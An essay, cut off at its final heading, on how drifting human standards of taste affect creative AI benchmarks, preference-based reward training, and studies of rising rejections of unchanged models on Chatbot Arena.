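# Measuring taste and style when standards change

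## What an evaluation of taste measures, and how votes become scores and rewards

Benchmarks for creative work are sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems that write stories, lay out web pages, or produce images, music and speech. Unlike a mathematics benchmark, a benchmark of short stories has no answer key, so its scores depend on what people think of the stories, and people's standards change. These changes affect the systems as well as their scores, because developers train many of the systems on records of what people preferred.

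A panel of readers might give a short story 4.4 out of 5, and two years later another panel might give the same text 2.9 and call it clichéd. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) defines clichés as phrases that have "lost their impact and originality through overuse", so a story's phrases can become clichés solely because other writers overuse them.

The two scores alone do not show that taste changed in those two years, because the two panels may have had different tastes to begin with. In March 2025 the *Guardian* published "A Machine-Shaped Hand", a 1,200-word story about AI and grief that ChatGPT had generated. *Literature Is Not a Vibe* (Dini, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was the first time AI writing had really struck him. Max Read's newsletter quoted the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who called the story "beautiful and moving", but also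 reported a good deal of contempt in the replies to Altman, and Read himself found a "corny sentimentality" in the style. The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* judged the story a failure as literature. If a benchmark had drawn its first panel from the story's admirers and its second from its critics, the score would have fallen sharply even if both panels had voted on the same day.

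### Taste and checkable craft

Subjective cultural quality is the part of a work's merit that competent judges can disagree about without any of them being wrong, such as its originality, style and emotional force. Checkable craft is the part a judge can settle by examining the work, such as whether an advertisement's lettering is legible or a story follows its brief.

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, had 28 independent creative professionals compare model outputs in pairs and score each one from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (did it follow the brief?), usability and visual appeal. The evaluators agreed with one another more about prompt adherence than about appeal. Models that followed the brief about equally well could also differ in appeal. For advertising images at the final stage of work, the image models Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored 4.00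 and 4.03 on prompt adherence, but 3.90 and 2.97 on visual appeal.

Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the line between competence and taste is blurred. Their evaluators treated competence as a threshold and used taste to judge among the works that passed it. On landing pages, agreement on the ranking fell from 0.484 for first ideas to 0.333 for final edits, when every model was producing an acceptable page (the measure is Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). These figures are rough because each field had only five evaluators. But if the pattern holds, outputs will become harder to score as models become more competent, because most of the remaining differences will be matters of taste.

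*Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes at the same division from the other side, by stripping the craft out. Its 1,800 pairs of creative texts match in correctness, factual accuracy and length, so that only creativity, style and emotional resonance should separate the preferred text from the other. The paper then tried reward models on them, that is, models trained to predict which output people will prefer. The common kind, which emits a bare score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, against 50% for a coin. Similar models reach 95% on an older test full of factual errors and safety violations. (Two of the eight rows behind the 52.7% are identical in seven genres out of eight, though they belong to different models, which looks like a copying slip; dropping one moves the mean by less than a point.)

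These models may have mostly learned to spot mistakes. Another possible explanation is that nothing stable was left to learn, since a pair entered the set if two of three annotators agreed on its direction. This second explanation cannot be complete, because one reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% on the English pairs. However, that was the best result of any model, and the three models of its type average about 65% over both languages.

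### The four parts of an evaluation target

The evaluation target is what a benchmark's makers intend it to measure, and it has four parts: the works, the judges, the question put to the judges, and the date. A story's score of 4.4 describes how particular readers answered a particular question in a particular year. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that the "true" order of quality behind its own creative-writing scores is not always well defined, and that collecting seven times as many verdicts averages out random variation but does not reduce real ambiguity. Naming the four parts removes some of that ambiguity, and the rest is honest disagreement among the named judges.

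A changed score can come from any of the four. The works may change because companies update the model behind a product without renaming it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the behaviour of ChatGPT's underlying model changed on several tasks between March and June 2023.

Changing the judges can reverse a result. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) started from studies that had reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction. Ordinary readers often preferred it, even to work by canonical authors, while literary experts preferred the human texts. Using five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, they modeled each reader's choices separately, based on 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups, one mainly of non-experts, who gave most weight to readability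 and richness of language, and one mainly of experts, who gave most weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through the story. This is decent evidence that readers differ systematically, but weaker evidence that expertise is the reason, because the experts and lay readers in these datasets mostly read different stories and answered different questionnaires.

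The question put to judges includes everything they are told about the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who believed named poets had written a set of poems rated them 0.81 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than people who believed an AI program had written them. If a benchmark began to label its AI entries halfway through, their scores could fall by most of a point, and a careless reader of the chart would conclude that the poems had become worse.

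The date matters because judges hold a norm, a standard of quality that a group of people shares at a given time, and norms change. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, Chen and colleagues found that voters judged unchanged models more harshly over time. To attribute a change in score to the date, one has to keep the works, the judges and the question the same, or correct for any changes in them. The two panels that read the invented story were made up of different people, and that alone prevents us from attributing a difference in their scores to the date.

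### Level drift and order change

Suppose the same people sat on both panels and answered the same question, but their norm changed in between. It can change in two ways. In level drift, judges become harsher or milder but still rank the works in the same order. In order change, they come to prefer a different work. The example below includes the story, as work A, and two others that the panel read alongside it.

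| Work | First year | Two years later, level drift | Two years later, order change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the story) | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| C | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Work A's score falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. Under level drift, every work loses 1.5 points, and adding 1.5 to each later score restores the first year's results. Real drift may be less uniform. If judges also bunch their scores together, the correction has to stretch the scale as well as shift it, but the order of the works stays the same. Under order change, no such correction exists. Any adjustment that treats equal scores equally and higher scores as better will leave B on top, and restoring A means overruling the later year's judges in favour of the earlier year's. The average is also an unreliable check, since it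 hasn't changed in the last column.

### Absolute and relative judgement

The form of the question put to raters determines which of these movements a benchmark can detect. In an absolute judgement, a rater assesses one work against a standard they have in mind, for example by scoring it from 1 to 5 or calling it "acceptable". In a relative judgement, the rater sees two works side by side and chooses between them.

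Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a quality threshold $r$. The voter rejects both answers if $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$ and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the perceived qualities are 3.6 and 3.2. With a threshold of 3, the voter picks the first answer. With a threshold of 4, the voter rejects both, though the first is still better. The threshold therefore affects whether the voter finds either answer acceptable, but not which one the voter considers better. Chen and colleagues point out that a higher threshold also changes which comparisons end in a choice, so the stronger answer keeps its share of the remaining votes only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that stay.

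The same reasoning applies to differences between people at one date, since one judge's 3 is another's 4. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 150 Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. For each of three categories of painting, five experts scored the works from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on five dimensions such as brush technique and composition. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.697 for the scores and 0.795 for the pairwise choices. It was higher for the choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension, and the difference tended to be larger on the more subjective dimensions.

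*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) lists two problems with asking people to choose between works: they may prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and their preference between two works may depend on what else is on offer. Choices and ratings can also reflect different opinions. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for answers from an early chatbot, and the preference implied by people's ratings disagreed with their direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure overstates the conflict, partly because two answers with the same rating count as disagreeing with any choice between them. Judgements also vary from person to person, and a fourth annotator matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half marks for some ties. But part of the conflict is real, since in some cases annotators gave the higher rating to the denser answer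 and then, with both answers in view, chose the more accurate one.

The form of the question people are asked can affect which method does better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scorer on choices and another on ratings, then used each to select the best answers from a chatbot that is now long obsolete. When people judged by choosing, the scorer trained on choices improved on the plain chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

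### From votes to ratings

A heap of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. The usual way to turn it into one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each item a single strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two strengths. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the strengths of works A and B,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The model can then also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and A should beat C about 69% of the time. The model can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

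Leaderboards usually print the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, the Elo scale, where 400 points stand for odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, since $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$.

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every rating changes none of the predicted votes. The votes therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and whoever runs the board sets it by convention. A rating of 1,200 this year represents the same quality as a rating of 1,200 two years ago only if something ties the two scales together. Choices alone also cannot reveal level drift. In the three-work example, voters whose standards had only hardened would still prefer A to B and B to C, so the ratings would not change, whereas an order change would show up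 at once. Zhao and colleagues recovered a meaningful scale by anchoring it to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Without those anchors, the average gap between two ways of converting the same choices into scores from 1 to 5 grew from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

A single strength per work also averages over the voters. *SlopBench* (2026) summarises a study by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of 115 voters and compared it with the pooled one. The average correlation was only 0.04. The same voters' rankings by Elo, which updates ratings after each vote, correlated with the pooled ranking at 0.43. Because the result depends so much on the method, noise in the individual rankings probably explains some of their disagreement with the pooled ranking, so 0.04 does not prove that the voters share no taste. Still, neither correlation suggests that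 a pooled ranking describes any one voter well.

### From votes to rewards

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula in training. They collect preference data, which are recorded human choices between model outputs or ratings of them, and use these data to train a reward model. For each prompt, the reward model scores the output people chose and the one they rejected, and training pushes the first score above the second until the formula makes the recorded choices likely. As with other Bradley–Terry scores, these have no fixed zero. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) note in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that a whole family of reward functions leads to the same preferences. A reward model can also learn from ratings by predicting the rating itself.

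Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model in place of the people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the language model moves away from a reference version of itself, so that training for a higher score does not erase everything else it has learned.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. At the optimum of the RLHF problem, the reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving that answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so this term cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model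 directly on the choices by raising the relative probability of the preferred answers.

All of this assumes, usually without stating it, that preferences do not change over time. Son and colleagues point out that in the standard methods the reward does not vary with time, an old vote counts as much as a recent one, and a real change of preference looks like errors in the labels. Suppose that 80 out of 100 voters prefer A to B in one year, and 20 out of 100 do two years later. Pooled, the votes are tied at 100 each, so a model fitted to them will rate the two works as equal, even though most voters preferred A in the first year and B in the second. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model let strengths vary with time, but they require the date of each vote. Ratings also bring level drift into training, because a reward model that learns from scores has to treat a 4 from a lenient year and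 a 4 from a strict year as the same quality.

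## How quickly standards of taste change

If preferences change every season rather than every century, pooling votes from different years does much more harm, and a benchmark's human verdicts go out of date much sooner. Researchers have measured the speed of change in poetry, pop music, film and clothing, mostly from records made for other purposes, such as book reviews and sales charts. These records cover far longer periods than any chatbot leaderboard.

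### Predicting one period's verdicts from another's

Histories of English-language poetry usually describe the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as a time of revolutions in style. Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, expected to find standards that changed every couple of decades. They collected 360 volumes of poetry from 1820 to 1919 that had been reviewed in a set of 14 selective periodicals, including the *Atlantic* and the *Edinburgh Review*. They picked another 360 at random from a large digital library, leaving out authors in the first group. Hostile reviews counted as much as favorable ones, because even a hostile review showed that an editor thought the book worth discussing.

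For each volume, a program counted how often the 3,200 most common words in the collection appeared. A logistic regression gave each word a positive or negative weight and combined the weighted counts into a probability that the volume belonged to the reviewed group. Underwood and Sellers tested the classifier only on authors whose books were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by recognising a poet. It sorted 79.2% of the volumes correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Graduate students and professors who study the period got 64% right, though they saw only single pages and the program had whole books. Concrete and bleak words such as "hollow" and "blind" raised the probability that a volume would be classed as reviewed, while "homes", "valour" and the first-person plural lowered it.

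Researchers can measure how much of one period's standard survives in another by training a classifier on the first period's books and testing its accuracy on the second's. The classifier's weights record the first period's standard, as far as word choice can express it. Suppose a classifier trained on the years 1845–69 then sorts volumes published around 1900. If editors still favour the same diction, its accuracy will hardly change. If the new standard is unrelated to the old one, accuracy will fall to about 50%. If editors have come to value exactly the words their predecessors avoided, accuracy will fall below 50%, because the classifier will put the volumes in reverse order.

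In this case, classifiers kept most of their accuracy across periods. Those trained on a single quarter of the century were right about 76.8% of the whole collection on average. Including the quarter that supplied the training data raises this figure, but probably not by much. A classifier that sorted 80% of its own quarter correctly would still need to average about 76% on the other three to reach it. Two classifiers that each covered half of the century were together no more accurate than one that covered all of it.

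The stable standard is a loose one, however. A review in a selective periodical shows only that editors thought the verse worth noticing, so the result concerns which kinds of verse met that minimum. Readers could have reordered the leading poets many times without changing the result, but a benchmark that compares one competent story with another depends on that finer ranking. Editors may also have changed their minds about things that word counts miss, such as free verse.

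Nationality probably also explains part of the accuracy. The digital library draws mostly on American collections, so the random group contains too many obscure Americans. The classifier correctly identified 83.5% of American and Canadian writers but only 74.7% of British and Irish ones. Its accuracy was just 66.7% for volumes from before 1840. Editors may have agreed less about style in those years, though the sources for that period are also thinner.

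Poetry in general, both reviewed and obscure, gradually moved toward the concrete and bleak diction that editors favoured, so a volume needed more and more of it to stand out. Underwood and Sellers describe the standard as "applied more exactingly as time passes", and they had to raise the dividing line between reviewed and random volumes with the date to reach 79.2% accuracy (a fixed line gives 77.5%). Their sample can't show whether editors became stricter or just had more of this verse to choose from, because it has similar numbers of reviewed and random volumes throughout.

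Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, ran much the same test on pop music and got a different result. They tried to predict which of more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015 had reached the top 100 singles chart. Software had labelled each song by genre, mood and sound, including whether it was happy or danceable. For each year from 1985 to 2013, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees. They then tested all 29 forests on the same songs from 2014, half of which had charted. The forest trained on 2013 was the most accurate, at 74%, and those trained on 2010 to 2013 did better than those trained on earlier years.

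Pooling the years allows a closer comparison with the poetry. A single forest trained on 2009–2013 reached 75%, but one trained on all the years since 1985 reached 70%. Adding older songs made the predictions worse, whereas extending the poetry from half a century to a whole century did not. With 1,052 songs in the test, chance can move these figures by a point or two, probably too little to explain the gap.

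Interiano and colleagues conclude that musical fashion is "relatively short-lived". But 70% accuracy is well above chance, so much of what separates hits from other songs must have lasted for decades. Charting songs were generally happier and more danceable than the rest, even as songs overall became less happy.

The evidence for fast change also has some weaknesses. The advantage of recent data was less clear when the test songs came from 2004 or 1994 instead. The chart also changed. It began to count downloads in 2004 and streams in 2014, and from 2007 a song no longer needed a physical release. A forest trained on 1990 may therefore do badly partly because the chart later measured something different. An artist's fame was also a steadier guide than the sound of the song. Knowing whether the artist had charted in the previous five years raised the 2013 forest's accuracy to 85% and reduced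 the disadvantage of the older forests.

### Separating shifts in scores from shifts in taste

A review or a place in the charts is a yes or a no. Star ratings also show how generous the judges are, and if the same people rate many works on known dates, a model can try to separate their generosity from their taste. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, did this for more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Slightly simplified, the model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives film $i$ on day $t$ as

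$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i \cdot p_u(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's leniency and $b_i$ is the film's general standing. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above the average film, and a critical user called Joe rates films 0.3 lower than the average user, so the first three terms predict 3.9. The last term raises or lowers the prediction according to how well the film's characteristics $q_i$ match the user's tastes $p_u$. A change in $b_u$ is level drift in one judge, since it moves all of that person's ratings together. Changes in $b_i$ can alter how films rank for the public as a whole, and changes in $p_u$ can alter how they rank for one person.

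Koren first measured the typical prediction error, in stars, without the matching term. With nothing varying over time, the error was 0.9799. Letting each film's standing change every ten weeks or so lowered it only to 0.9771. Letting each user's leniency drift gradually as well lowered it to 0.9731, and adding a separate adjustment for each user on each day lowered it to 0.9605. So most of the improvement came from changes that lasted a single day. Koren suggests that these may reflect the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account, none of which is a change in a norm.

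In the full model, allowing for time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799, or about 1.3%. That was a good gain for this dataset, since the model that allowed for time had a lower error with 10 dimensions of taste than a simpler model without time had with 200. But Koren does not report how much of the gain came from changes in taste alone, because the full model lets leniency, standing and taste all vary.

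Another of the paper's results suggests that a lot of taste persisted over those six years. Koren's predictions were best when he gave older ratings as much weight as newer ones. This doesn't prove that taste stayed the same, since old ratings also help to show which films appeal to the same people.

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. People who had been rating films since before 2003 showed the same jump, so new customers were not the cause. Koren's model splits the rise into two parts. The part that reflects how well films matched each customer's taste began to climb steadily, probably because Netflix had become better at recommending films. The rest jumped once and then stayed up. One possible cause of that jump is a change in the rating labels, with five stars going from something like "superb movie" to "loved it". In that case, customers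 were answering a different question, and scores rose without anyone thinking better of any film.

Ratings can also miss a change in taste if people rate only things whose look already appeals to them. He and McAuley (2016), in *Ups and Downs*, therefore studied which clothes people bought. They treated Amazon reviews from March 2003 to July 2014 as signs of a purchase. The reviews covered about 330,000 items of women's clothing and 100,000 of men's. An image-recognition network converted each product photograph into numbers describing the item's appearance, and the model learned which appearances attracted buyers in each period. The fitting procedure also set the boundaries between these periods, or epochs. The model worked best with ten epochs, averaging about 14 months each.

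To test the model, He and McAuley measured how often it ranked an item a shopper had bought above one the shopper hadn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. For women's clothing, a model that used appearance but ignored dates scored 0.7834. Letting the appeal of each look vary by epoch raised the score to 0.8117, and adding other changes over time, such as the popularity of a product category, raised it to 0.8210. The corresponding scores for men's clothing were 0.7841, 0.8064 and 0.8084. He and McAuley also tried smooth curves like Koren's, but these didn't work because fashion changed too abruptly.

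Fourteen months is not the lifespan of a fashion, though, because five epochs did nearly as well as ten, scoring 0.8148 for women's clothing and 0.8074 for men's. He and McAuley also drew their test purchases at random from each shopper's whole history, so they showed that dates help explain past purchases, which is easier than forecasting future ones. People can only buy what shops offer, so a change in supply may also look like a change in taste.

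Old looks can also return. The model's popularity scores for Hawaiian shirts, ski jackets and two other styles rose from 2009, consistent with a published account of a revival of 1950s and 1980s menswear. Four hand-picked styles are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, people can return to a standard they had abandoned.

### Habituation and distinction

Attempts to measure fashion are much older than these models. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* describes a 1919 study in which the anthropologist A. Kroeber analysed women's dress across the nineteenth century and suggested that most social phenomena follow similar curves of growth, climax and decline. Two common explanations for the decline are habituation, where people tire of a feature they meet too often, as happens with a cliché, and distinction, where people give up a feature because of who else has adopted it.

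The sociologist Georg Simmel gave the best-known account of distinction. As *The Hunt Opinion Model* summarises it, fashion needs a stratified society in which people regard some others as worth imitating. Once the imitators catch up, the people they copied have a reason to move on. The paper notes that blue jeans don't fit this account well, since they became fashionable in the mid-twentieth century partly as a celebration of working people.

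First names offer a way to tell habituation, which depends on how much of something a person has seen or heard, from distinction, which depends on whom the person associates it with. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice*, which covers UK names from 1838 to 2016, proposes that parents choose rare names for their rarity, which makes the names more common and so less appealing. This combines the two causes, but the spellings in the data favour distinction. Rebekah, Aimee and Ashleigh each became more popular after Rebecca, Amy and Ashley had done so. About 4% of the names in two recent decades of data occur in only one year, among them Abygayle and Abaigael. Because "Aimee" sounds the same as "Amy", choosing it would not help a parent who is tired of hearing the name, but it would make the child stand out on paper.

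*Popularity and diversity* (2025) reports that the most popular names have made up a shrinking share of the total in the United States, Japan, Germany and other countries, as well as in England and Wales. A stronger wish to be distinctive would produce this trend, but so would a more varied population.

Researchers can't identify what caused a fashion from the shape of its rise and fall alone. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, modelled the spread of first names as an infection with delay and memory, and found that names fall about as fast as they rise. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, found the same link between fast rises and fast falls when people copy one another's preferences as well as their choices. Neither explanation requires an elite for others to imitate. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*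 notes that a recent rise in popularity may attract people who want to look fashionable and repel people who want to avoid whatever is in fashion. Researchers who study only successful fads will mostly see the attraction.

Some evidence suggests that boredom with what is common and the wish to differ from others are not the main causes of changes in taste. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* examined three decades of sampling, the practice of reusing pieces of older recordings in new ones. The data best matched simulations in which producers slightly preferred samples that were already popular. If either motive were the main one, producers should have avoided popular samples.

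However, people can also conform within a group to differ from outsiders, and the same paper mentions reports that producers use certain samples to show that they belong to a community. *The cultural evolution of distortion in music* (2025) builds a formal model from this combination. *The Origins of Fashion* (2026) draws on archaeology and anthropology to make the related argument that fashion allows limited variation within shared conventions, but it does not measure how fast fashions change.

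Habituation better explains slow changes that keep going in one direction. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* cites work reporting that tritones, which traditional theory treats as dissonant, became steadily more frequent over the history of Western classical music. Perhaps listeners who had got used to a little dissonance needed more of it for the same effect. Poetry's drift toward bleaker and more concrete words looks similar.

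But Underwood and Sellers found that a volume's predicted chance of a review tracked the author's date of birth more closely than the date of publication. If individual poets had been tiring of the older diction, their later books should have followed the newer style. Much of the change seems instead to have come from younger poets replacing older ones. This finding is about poets, so it doesn't show whether editors and readers grew tired of anything. He and McAuley's study of Amazon shoppers doesn't settle that question either. Modelling changes in each person's taste made little difference, but most of the shoppers were active too briefly to show such changes.

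### Fast and slow domains

Classification accuracy, errors in star ratings and ranking scores cannot be converted to a common rate of change, so any comparison between these domains is rough.

| Domain | Verdict | Years | Pace of change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Notice in a selective periodical | 1820–1919 | Old standards still predict well decades later | Little order change, perhaps slow level drift |
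| Films | Star rating | 2000–2005 | Leniency varies by the day, and older ratings stay useful | Level drift, plus order change of unknown size |
| Pop songs | Entry into the top 100 | 1985–2015 | Five recent years predict better than three decades | Order change |
| Clothing | Purchase | 2003–2014 | Epochs of about 14 months fit best | Order change |

Measured standards of taste change quickly in clothing and pop music and slowly in poetry. People's use of taste to set themselves apart could explain part of the difference, because others see what someone wears more often than what they read. The measures also differ, since reaching the top 100 is a much more selective standard than being worth a review.

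Standards within a single domain also change at different speeds. In music, tritones have become more common over centuries, while *Modelling song popularity as a contagious process* cites a study by Mauch and colleagues in which particular timbres came and went in the US charts within 50 years. The makers of a music benchmark would therefore need to know how fast opinion changes about the quality they score.

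Only the film study measured level drift directly. The other studies could not, because of how they collected their verdicts. A top 100 always has a hundred songs, so it would still be full if the public became harder to please. He and McAuley's model cannot show level drift either, because it compares items with each other using the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the film ratings, where both kinds of change were visible, the level of the scores was less stable than the ranking. The level varied from day to day and jumped by about 0.2 stars in early 2004, while years-old ratings still helped to predict which films a person would like. An average score on a creative benchmark could therefore go out of date within months even if the ranking stays the same. For work that follows fashion as closely as clothing does, the ranking may also need new comparisons every year or two.

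## What happens when unchanged work is judged again

Sales charts and reviews record what people chose, but the songs, clothes and books on offer changed as their tastes did. To isolate changes in taste, researchers can show judges the same work at different dates and hide where it came from, so that its age or maker can't sway them. If the question and setting also stay the same, a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the judges.

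Chatbot Arena unintentionally ran a huge test of this kind by keeping old models in circulation while adding new ones. Speech researchers have deliberately run smaller tests by playing synthetic voices from past competitions to new listeners.

### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

Arena picks the two models that answer each visitor's request and reveals their names only after the vote. The visitor can vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad".

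Chen and colleagues analysed the public log of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions. Some of these versions were dated releases that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314. Others, such as llama-2-70b-chat, had a single published set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models in different months.

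In Chen and colleagues' threshold model, voters might reject the same two models more often than before for three reasons. The voters' threshold may have risen. Voters may be reading more closely and noticing more flaws, so that the same answer seems worse. Or the answers may actually have got worse, for example because people now ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues describe voters as pickier in either of the first two cases, which they can't distinguish using the votes. They devote most of their work to ruling out the third.

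They measured the change with a regression:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left-hand side is 1 if vote $i$, on pair $p$ at time $t$, was "both are bad", and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$, a fixed effect, gives every pair of models its own baseline. Pairs of weak models have higher baselines than pairs of strong ones, so better models joining the site can't by themselves change $\beta$, the monthly rise in rejections of the same pair. The vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds optional facts about the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is what remains unexplained.

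The change is almost invisible without unchanged models as a baseline. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Within the same pair of unchanged models, however, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a rise very unlikely to be due to chance.

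The pace of the rise is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and a typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site together for only about two months, so the long-run trend comes from linking many short, overlapping comparisons. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. When Chen and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each calendar month, the rejection rate for the same pair was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. That is about 1.2 points a month, which is probably a better guide to the whole period than 1.71.

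A simpler method is to compare votes on the same pairs of models over time, without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, although the later votes came only 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average. The pairs included some of the strongest models available in 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, as well as small open ones.

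Judges can also become more lenient with time. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

### Prompts, servers and buttons

Arena's visitors wrote their own prompts, so the tasks changed even though the models did not. If people had begun to ask harder questions, they would have received worse answers from the same models. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned to every prompt using the same criteria. This reduced the rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. For easy English prompts with a single exchange, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

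The log contains no text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways that the tags don't capture. Chen and colleagues calculated how strong these hidden differences would have to be to explain the whole trend. Under the usual assumptions for this method, they would need to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones. That result depends on how much of the variation in votes a perfect description of the prompts could explain. If it could explain 23%, about twelve times what the recorded features explain, hidden differences no stronger than the recorded ones would be enough. That share seems high for a single yes-or-no vote, but only repeated votes on identical prompts and saved answers could rule it out.

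An unchanged model can also behave differently if its host gives it new instructions or a new limit on length. To check for this, Chen and colleagues examined 40 models and found only 8 whose answers stayed about the same length over at least three months. Answer length changed a lot even for some models with fixed weights. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by 5.9% a month. Changes in what people asked could explain some of this, but "unchanged" clearly describes these models more loosely than it does a saved poem or recording. When both models in a pair were among the 8, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than without this check.

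The voting page also changed during the period. Its public code shows 56 revisions, eleven of them major. The rejection rate shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the major revisions, and by the same average at 36 comparison dates. Between revisions, the rate rose by 1.03 points a month when Chen and colleagues divided the data at all 56 revisions, and by 2.61 when they divided it only at the major ones. On 7 August 2024, in the last week of data, traffic and the rejection rate both rose sharply. The cause is not clear from the log. Without that week, the overall rise is 1.56 points a month.

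The estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 across 28 versions of the analysis and was statistically significant in all but one. That version used only the few prompts that recurred frequently, and its estimate of 1.61 was close to the main one.

### The same voters and the newcomers

Even if the models and tasks had stayed the same, harsher votes would not prove that anyone had changed their mind. Product ratings often fall because the keenest buyers come first and less enthusiastic ones follow. Arena's early visitors may also have been more enthusiastic than later ones.

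To test this, Chen and colleagues used a separate baseline for each voter and each pair. Among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. They also found 11,642 votes in which the same voter had judged the same pair more than a month apart. In these votes, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, with a much larger standard error of 0.68. The voters who stayed became harsher, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise.

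Newcomers were harsher as well. Chen and colleagues compared the first recorded votes of people who arrived on different dates. The chance that a voter rejected both answers from a given pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. These voters had no recorded history on Arena, so they must have brought the higher standard with them, perhaps from using other AI products. They may also have been different kinds of people from the first arrivals.

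Both comparisons treat each network address, which the log records in disguised form, as one voter. A family or an office can share one address, and a regular visitor who changes networks looks like a newcomer. The split between old and new voters is therefore imprecise, but later voters were harsher in both groups.

Chen and colleagues suspect that better models raised everyone's expectations, but their data can't confirm it. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well. For instance, press coverage of AI's mistakes could have made people read more closely. The arrival of a new best model also had no consistent effect. Rejections of older pairs fell by 1.3 points when gpt-4-turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by about 5 points when gpt-4o appeared a month later.

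### Did the ranking hold?

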